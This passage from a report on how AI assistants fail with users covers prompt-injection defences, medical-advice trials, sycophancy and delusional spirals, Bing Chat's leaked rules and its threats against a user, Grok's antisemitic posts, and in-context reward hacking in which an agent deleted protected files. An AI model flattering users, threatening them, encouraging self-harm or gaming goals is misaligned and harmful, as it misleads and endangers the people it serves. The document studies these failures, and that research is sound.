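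### Designing the system so that obedience does no harm

The other kind of defence assumes that the model will sometimes obey a planted command, and limits what can happen when it does. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates planning a task from reading untrusted text. Suppose the hiker asks her assistant to summarise the blog post and email the summary to her friend Anna. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

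1. A planning model sees the hiker's request but not the post. It writes a short program that fetches the post, obtains a summary and sends it to Anna.
2. A second model reads the post and writes the summary. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if it obeys a planted command.
3. The software that runs the program keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. The summary came from the post, and Anna's address from the hiker.
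4. Before each action, the software checks that record against a security policy. The policy might allow text from a web page to go to a recipient whom the hiker named, but forbid sending her private mail to an address that came from a page.

The planning model never reads the post, so a command in it to forward her mail doesn't affect the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts the programs and connections an agent can use. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that steals data, but CaMeL can use the data's origin to decide whether to allow the message. CaMeL also works with a rented model because it requires no retraining.

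In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use email, banking and similar tools. The loss is modest on average, but it is larger when the assistant must read something before it can know what to do. If the hiker asks it to do whatever Anna's latest email requests, the planning model cannot write a complete program in advance. Someone also has to write the security policies, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate work.

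The protection also has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of its features make it hard to analyse a plan before it runs and to give strong guarantees about where data will flow. CaMeL does not ensure that the summary is true, either. The text planted in the post can still cause the second model to call a poisonous mushroom edible, and the software will deliver that summary to Anna as the hiker asked.

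Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler. It limits an agent to at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The third property is broader than Willison's version because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data out.

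This rule removes functions, so how much it inconveniences people depends on what they want from the assistant. The hiker's assistant could read the blog post and her mail in one session if it could not send or change anything. To send a message as well, it would need her approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring such approval for payments, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. It also recommends that the application check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. That check stops an agent from reading a colleague's files, but not from misusing the hiker's own mail, because she is authorised to read and send it.

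## How users and assistants fail together

The attacks in the previous section depend on an outsider planting text where an assistant will read it. But the user also writes part of the context, and she can mislead the model without meaning to. She may leave out an important symptom when asking for medical advice, or ask a question that assumes its own answer. In a long conversation, her beliefs and the model's replies can reinforce each other.

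### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this helps people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

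The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of three models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' lists.

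For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
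| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, and it was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

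The groups did not differ significantly in the action they chose. About 43% of these choices across the trial were right, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Using the models made people worse at naming what might be wrong, but the trial does not show that it led to worse decisions about where to seek care.

### Where the information was lost

In the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified, averaged over the three models, fell from 94.9% to about 69% when a participant described the symptoms. It fell by more than 34 further percentage points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

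Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A list needed only one match to count as correct, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring does not explain why the control group did better under the same rules.

To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

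Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly sent her to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant's omission contributed to the bad advice, because a sudden headache is a typical sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition in the scenario. But the model also made a mistake. The symptoms in the shorter message can also mean meningitis, so it should have treated them as urgent too.

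The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another two, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants narrowed the answer by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

The second loss occurred after the model had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one of them said the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

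Web search did not help with this step. Command R+ named a relevant condition more often than the other two models. But its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average, although the margins of error overlap.

### Exams and simulated patients gave the wrong picture

Developers often use exam questions to support claims about their models' medical ability. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The questions covered the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. These scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

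Simulated patients seem closer to real use, but they named a relevant condition far more often than the human participants did. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

The simulated patients were also much more uniform than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in either all ten attempts or none. Their results weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult when choosing an action, but not which they would find difficult when naming conditions. Tests with simulated users who describe their symptoms clearly and act on the reply miss the failures that occur when real people describe symptoms unclearly or don't act on the reply. The researchers concluded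 that safety tests should include real people.

### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using those models would do better.

Several later tests use newer models but no users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tests 22 models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, gave the right advice 74% of the time. GPT-5 was the only model that did not always recognise the emergencies, though there were only two emergency cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests the consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies,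 even though doctors had written the descriptions. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly but told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that how testers ask the question also affects such figures. A complete description written by a doctor also skips the stage at which most of Bean and colleagues' participants first ran into trouble. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, because the test begins after someone has turned vague complaints into a clear case. A real message may say only "I feel dizzy". In one *CARE-Bench* example, the reply to that message contains sensible medical content but puts the necessary question at the very end, where a dizzy person may not reach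 it.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether better questions from the assistant help. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either by working through a doctor's standard questions or by choosing their own. When participants later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether the assistant had included it in its top five suggestions.

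The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with questions the model chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, these users had real symptoms. The same model did better when its instructions changed, so an assistant can recover much of what users leave out by asking questions.

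The accuracy figures describe the assistant's list of suggestions, not what users understood or did afterwards, so they do not address the second loss. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which makes both the app and the model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 users of the Google Health app, comes closer to addressing that loss. People who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a structured assistant more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a plain chatbot. But feeling prepared is different from having drawn the right conclusion, which Bean and colleagues measured.

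### When the user's words suggest the answer

Users can also mislead an assistant by including too much. In the ChatGPT Health test, some descriptions mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these remarks shifted the recommendation, usually towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (margin of error 3.7 to 36.6). An odds ratio of 11.7 would turn a 5% chance into about 38%. The symptoms were the same, so the model was giving weight to an opinion from someone with no medical knowledge. A worried patient might well pass on such a remark in good faith.

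Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In an experiment described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people new to a task worked with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. The researchers recorded participants' beliefs before and after, and found that the less sycophantic chatbot turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The experiment involved ordinary problem-solving and did not test the effect on deeply held delusions.

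### How a belief can harden over a long conversation

A longer conversation adds a feedback loop. The user mentions a suspicion, and the model responds with interest or agreement. The user reads this as support and states the idea more confidently in her next message. The context now contains her stronger claim and the model's earlier agreement, and both make the model more likely to agree again.

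Ordinary mistakes can persist in a similar way. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' follow-up questions from an online forum where doctors answer. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. After one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. Some of that increase may come from difficult cases that produce wrong answers throughout the conversation.

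A user doesn't have to be gullible for a sycophantic chatbot to mislead her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. Even she could become confident in a false idea after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Neither preventing the chatbot from making false claims nor telling her that it might be sycophantic removed the effect.

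A simplified example shows why true statements are not enough. Suppose a user gives a conspiracy theory even odds. Ten facts bear on it. Five of them each double the odds that it is true, and the other five each halve them. Someone who hears all ten ends up where she started. A chatbot that mentions only the five favourable facts raises the odds to

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1

or about 97%. It has not made a false statement, and a user who assumes that she has heard a fair selection has made no error in reasoning. Chandra and colleagues' result establishes that such a spiral is possible in principle, but a mathematical model cannot show how often it happens to real people.

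### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided to change the system prompt, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

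During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores responses with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

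The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Tests before the launch had produced few warning signs. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The user trial had a more basic weakness, because it measured approval, and people are likely to approve of an assistant that has just supported their mistaken belief.

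### Logs from people who were harmed

From mid-2025, journalists reported on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some cases led to lawsuits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users. One log ends with the user's suicide. Many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Where the model was known, most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

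A language model labeled each message, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

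Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

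These studies are large collections of case reports. They document what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, and even a few such replies are serious. But the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. The logs also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. People with psychosis have long built radio and television into their delusions, and some of these users might have become ill anyway.

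Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to test whether chatbots only echoed their users. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message, from either side, raises the predicted odds by an amount that shrinks with every turn:

influence after n turns = β × 2^(−n/h)

Here β is the initial strength and h is the half-life, the number of turns after which half the influence remains. Strength is on a logarithmic scale, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for three turns.

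| Whose message affects whom | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns (h) | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User affects chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot affects user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot affects its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User affects own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest, and because these effects add up from message to message, it was also the largest on average over the conversations. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the equations made the predictions significantly worse.

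This fits a loop better than a passive echo. But it shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones. A worsening illness could affect both, for example by making the user steer the conversation in ways the labels miss. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would expose people to chatbots that behave differently and see who develops delusions.

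### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Researchers can still experiment on the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 of the harmed users and had newer models write the next reply at every point. The users' words stay the same, so any difference in the replies comes from the model.

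The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, was 86.2% in the original replies, but this is misleadingly high because the researchers had picked passages where the chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o's rate was 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, which is the fairer baseline. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm at a rate of 63.2%, compared with 5.0% for a small Qwen model. Newer models were not always better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

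The researchers then kept the final messages the same and added earlier parts of the conversation. With 350 more messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Part of such an increase could come from the model copying the chatbot's earlier bad replies. After allowing for that, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

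Replay can overstate a new model's risk, because the model has to continue a conversation that an older, more sycophantic one helped to create and that it might never have reached itself. Replay can also understate the risk, because the new model's replies never influence the user and the test therefore misses the feedback loop between them. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) has this second limitation too, because it sends fifteen models the same 30 messages from a man who gradually becomes psychotic. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.1, ended the conversation when it received the last message.

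A simulated user can react to a chatbot's replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes 34-turn conversations between chatbots and simulated users that imitate real people's writing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and compared ChatGPT with the same models accessed through the programming interface that most researchers use. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice) as GPT-5. Through the programming interface, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. These results are better evidence about the chatbots than about people, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

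### User error or a sycophantic model?

Assistants share the blame for the medical failures, even though users left out symptoms and ignored good advice. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model, and blaming the user is fair in that case. But most people who leave out a symptom do not know that it matters, which is why doctors ask questions. Breda and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that assistants share the blame. It randomly assigned users to assistants with different instructions, and the assistants that asked more questions were more accurate, which should not have happened if only the users were at fault.

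Whether Bean and colleagues found an interaction failure depends partly on what counts as harm. The models did well alone, people did better with ordinary search, and neither exam results nor tests with simulated patients predicted the outcome, so the combination was clearly at fault. But participants' decisions about where to seek care were no worse than the control group's, so much of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is a benefit that users failed to get. The harm is clearer in single cases, such as when GPT-4o advised a person with signs of a brain haemorrhage to lie down.

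The second objection is that delusional spirals are plain sycophancy, a fault in the model rather than a product of interaction. For the GPT-4o update, this is largely right. Testing the model on foolish plans and angry complaints would probably have revealed the problem without real users, and OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. Separate training changes did interact with each other in a sense, but this happened inside the model.

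The effect of a long history is harder to explain this way. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that extra messages increased delusional behaviour and expressions of attachment but had no clear effect on sycophancy. A low sycophancy score on short prompts therefore does not guarantee a safe response to the same message after several hundred others. Better models reduce the problem, as the fall from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4 shows, but GPT-5.4 also behaved worse as the history grew.

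## When an assistant's output comes back as its input

A model's replies influence its later ones in the same conversation because they stay in the context. A reply can also enter a new conversation if a user posts a screenshot of it, a journalist writes about it, or the assistant publishes it online, and a search later retrieves that page. The user in that conversation may never have seen the original reply.

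The returning text can do harm in two ways. The model may treat it as evidence and repeat a false claim, or treat it as a cue for how to behave, for example when the page describes the assistant as hostile or the user as its enemy.

### Corrections that spread the mistake

In March 2023, shortly after Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, a user asked Bard when Google would shut it down. Bard replied that Google had already done so on March 21, for lack of adoption. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) traces the claim to a joke on the forum Hacker News that Google would close Bard in a year. The joke does not explain the date or reason Bard gave. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) reports that someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure, so Bard's original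 error may have come from another chatbot's text.

By March 22, Microsoft's Bing Chat was also telling users that Bard had closed, citing the Windows Central article, whose headline called the claim an obvious mistake. Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, described what happened next in *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023). After about a day, Bing replied that it could not comment. Later it correctly answered that Bard was still running and cited the same article, so the article alone was not at fault for the earlier error. Endicott did not know what had changed. He worried that readers would blame him for the false story, since Bing's answer linked to his article without showing its headline.

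The advice to put glue on pizza came back in a similar way. Google had stopped showing AI Overviews for the searches that had produced it, but a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". According to 9to5Google, the new overview took its answer from news articles about the original mistake. Google soon stopped showing overviews for that search too.

A report about an error has to repeat the error, so it may match a search about that error better than any other page. News coverage filled the data void about quantities of glue because cookbooks don't discuss them. Restricting satire and forum jokes does not help here because the articles were accurate. The model has to distinguish a claim that a page makes from one that the page only reports.

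### When AI-written articles fill the search results

The loop can also start from ordinary answers, because people publish articles written with AI and assistants retrieve them. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" They began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. In their most realistic version, each round had four steps:

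1. A search selected the best-matching passages from the pool of pages.
2. The model answered the question ten times from those passages.
3. The model expanded one of its answers into an online article.
4. The article joined the pool for the next round.

In two other versions, the new articles replaced the original pages, either one per round or all at once. The researchers counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. For questions that did not call for a list, every pair of answers had to be paraphrases of each other.

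Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest test with search, which covered 742 questions comparing products, places or people, the rate of collapse rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end. Answers collapsed only when the researchers added articles written by the model. Which items survived depended partly on chance. In one version with a question about the best video games of all time, all of the first ten answers named *Half-Life*, but none of the last ten did.

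The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Its articles tended to answer the question more directly, but this did not explain the whole gap. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the original pages. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model favoured its own reasoning or its own style.

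The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of collapse, because nobody else publishes anything while it runs. It also doesn't show that deployed assistants are already collapsing. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and most of their questions are the kind marketers care about. Identical lists of video games harm few people, and answers sometimes agree because they are right. Collapse is more dangerous if the pages that drop out would have corrected a mistake.

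This loss may not show up in accuracy scores. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and added AI-written pages until these made up 67% of the pool. The AI-written share of the top ten results rose to about 80%, while the accuracy of the answers stayed at roughly 68–70%. The new pages combined content from the originals and were correct more often (67% against 52%), so it is not surprising that accuracy held up. But a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that it had lost most of its independent sources.

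The researchers then repeated the test with pages that contained deliberate errors. With the simple retriever BM25, these pages took up as many as 24% of the top ten places, but the answering model cited almost none of them, and accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. This is reassuring for questions that other pages answer well, but less so for a data void, where the model may find no page that contradicts the false one.

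### Bing Chat and Marvin von Hagen

A returning page can also change how an assistant treats its user. Microsoft gave a first group of users access to Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, and Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) document what happened to one of them, a 23-year-old German student called Marvin von Hagen:

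1. Von Hagen told the chatbot that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it to print the "Sydney document", after its internal codename. It produced a list of rules, which included an order to keep them secret because they were "confidential and permanent".
2. He posted a screenshot on Twitter.
3. Five days later, he gave the chatbot his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. He also asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him.
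4. The software searched the web for "Marvin von Hagen" and for "Bing Chat".
5. The reply correctly described his studies and mentioned his tweets about the rules. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and stated that the rules were more important than not harming him. It added that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

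Three inputs contributed to this reply. The model's instructions made its rules secret, von Hagen's question asked it to weigh those rules against his safety, and the search results showed that he had already published the rules. Time reports that he asked only what Bing knew about him, and it quotes a slightly milder reply that also called him a potential threat. Bing Chat had no tools to carry out a threat, and von Hagen said he did not feel in danger.

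Vice quotes a reply to another user in which Bing Chat dismissed a report about its weaknesses as a hoax by "someone who wants to harm me or my service".

### Whether the model was hostile anyway

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, attributed Bing Chat's behaviour to the model. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he collected examples of threats and insults and wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI appeared to have fine-tuned it surprisingly badly, since ChatGPT rarely behaved this way. He also raised the "scary hypothesis" that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger and more capable models.

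One reader objected that a model can output a threatening sentence without planning to harm anyone. Hubinger replied that he was judging the model by what its makers presumably wanted, and Microsoft surely did not want its chatbot to threaten customers. His claim therefore doesn't depend on what, if anything, the model intended.

Some of the hostile replies were unrelated to pages about Bing. In one conversation that Willison reproduces, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and that the film had not come out. When the user disagreed, it accused him of bad intentions and demanded an apology. The hostility also predates the leaked rules. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) links to a forum post of November 23, 2022, in which a user in India complained that a preview of the chatbot was misbehaving.

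Poor training is a likely cause. The discussion under Hubinger's post cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to release the chatbot without more training. One commenter suggested that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback and that unpredictable search results made matters worse. Microsoft's explanation was that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. This explanation fits the quarrel about the film better than von Hagen's exchange, which appears to have begun with the question about his rules.

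An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A tester would save the search results and ask Bing's model von Hagen's question many times, with his real posts, with ordinary pages about him, and with no pages. Threats should be common in all three conditions if the model was hostile anyway, but rare without his posts if the posts were necessary. Repeating the test with ChatGPT's model and the same instructions would show whether better training prevented the problem. The public evidence is mostly screenshots that people shared because they were striking, so it cannot show how often the model made threats.

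On the existing evidence, the model tended to turn hostile, and the search results helped determine whom it targeted. Von Hagen's case therefore only partly meets the definition of an interaction failure. Tests with argumentative users would have revealed the hostility, but not that looking up a user's name could trigger it.

The commenter who suspected that Microsoft had skipped part of the training also pointed out that the loop would continue, because articles about Sydney were now on the web, where any later model could retrieve them or train on them. The commenter later reported similar personas in other chatbots, though the resemblance does not show where those personas came from. A clearer example appeared in 2025.

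### Grok's 16 hours on X

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X, in the same threads as their posts. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to the software around the model added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt.

The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In one episode, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a Texas flood as "future fascists". According to PolitiFact, Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism, and used a phrase from an antisemitic meme. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

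xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions and checking whether its behaviour changed, a method called ablation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Grok's replies were also posts in the thread, so a hateful reply could influence the next one.

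The publicity then created a longer loop, in which Grok's output became news and, within about a week, came back to the assistant as information about its identity. On July 15, xAI reported that the newly launched Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. Willison (2025) records that one search found the viral meme in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. In response, xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would not rely on the stated beliefs of its earlier versions.

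### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), stated that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in a narrow sense if, as xAI reported, the update changed the instructions but not the model. The ablations also support the claim that the instructions were necessary for the behaviour.

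xAI's ablations varied the instructions but kept the model the same, so they could not measure how much the model contributed. The lines in question told the assistant to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence, not to praise Hitler, and a model with stronger safety training might have followed them without praising him. To test this, xAI could give the same threads and instructions to several other models and publish how often each produced hateful replies. If the rates were similar, the company's explanation would be much stronger.

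xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which implies that an earlier version of Grok had run with them. Another test is to check whether that version praised Hitler. If it did not, something else must have changed as well, perhaps the model.

Other reports give reasons to doubt xAI's account. According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack some of the controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. Such controls are normally part of the model, so this is consistent with what xAI said about the underlying model but not about the version on X. Experts told The American Prospect (2025) that Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its system prompt, or both, to make it more right-wing.

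*xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget also notes that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted. If the earlier posts in those threads contained nothing hateful, mirroring cannot explain the replies. The line about political correctness could still explain them, so these cases weaken part of xAI's account but don't prove that the model was to blame.

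Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. The company published its new system prompt, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that it disclosed little about Grok's training. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In May 2025, xAI had already blamed an "unauthorized modification" for a reply in which Grok denied the Holocaust, and had promised more checks on changes to its prompts. Lawmakers asked xAI what those checks were and whether any test before the updates had given warning signs (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

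### Feedback loops in experiments

Grok's instructions called for engaging replies, and a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests why that is risky. They studied what they called in-context reward hacking, in which a model gets better at a stated goal over several rounds while the side effects get worse. The model receives no further training and only sees its earlier attempts and the response to them. According to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a Twitter agent that tried to increase engagement, and its tweets became more toxic. In a separate task, an agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its job.

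Wan and colleagues write the definition as two conditions. In simplified notation, H is how helpful the agent's work is, S is how safe it is, and the subscripts give the round:

Hₜ > H₁ and Sₜ < S₁

A test that looks only at the first round cannot detect this, because the definition compares later rounds with the first.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. They also tested the models as tool-using agents in a simulated environment, on tasks where mistakes could leak private data or lose money. Their remedy, LCO, first has the model list three to five safety constraints for the task. It then generates several candidate outputs, combines and rewrites them, and picks one that balances safety with usefulness.

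| Model | Tweet runs with rising toxicity | With LCO | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 46% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 37% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 53% | 33% | 6% |

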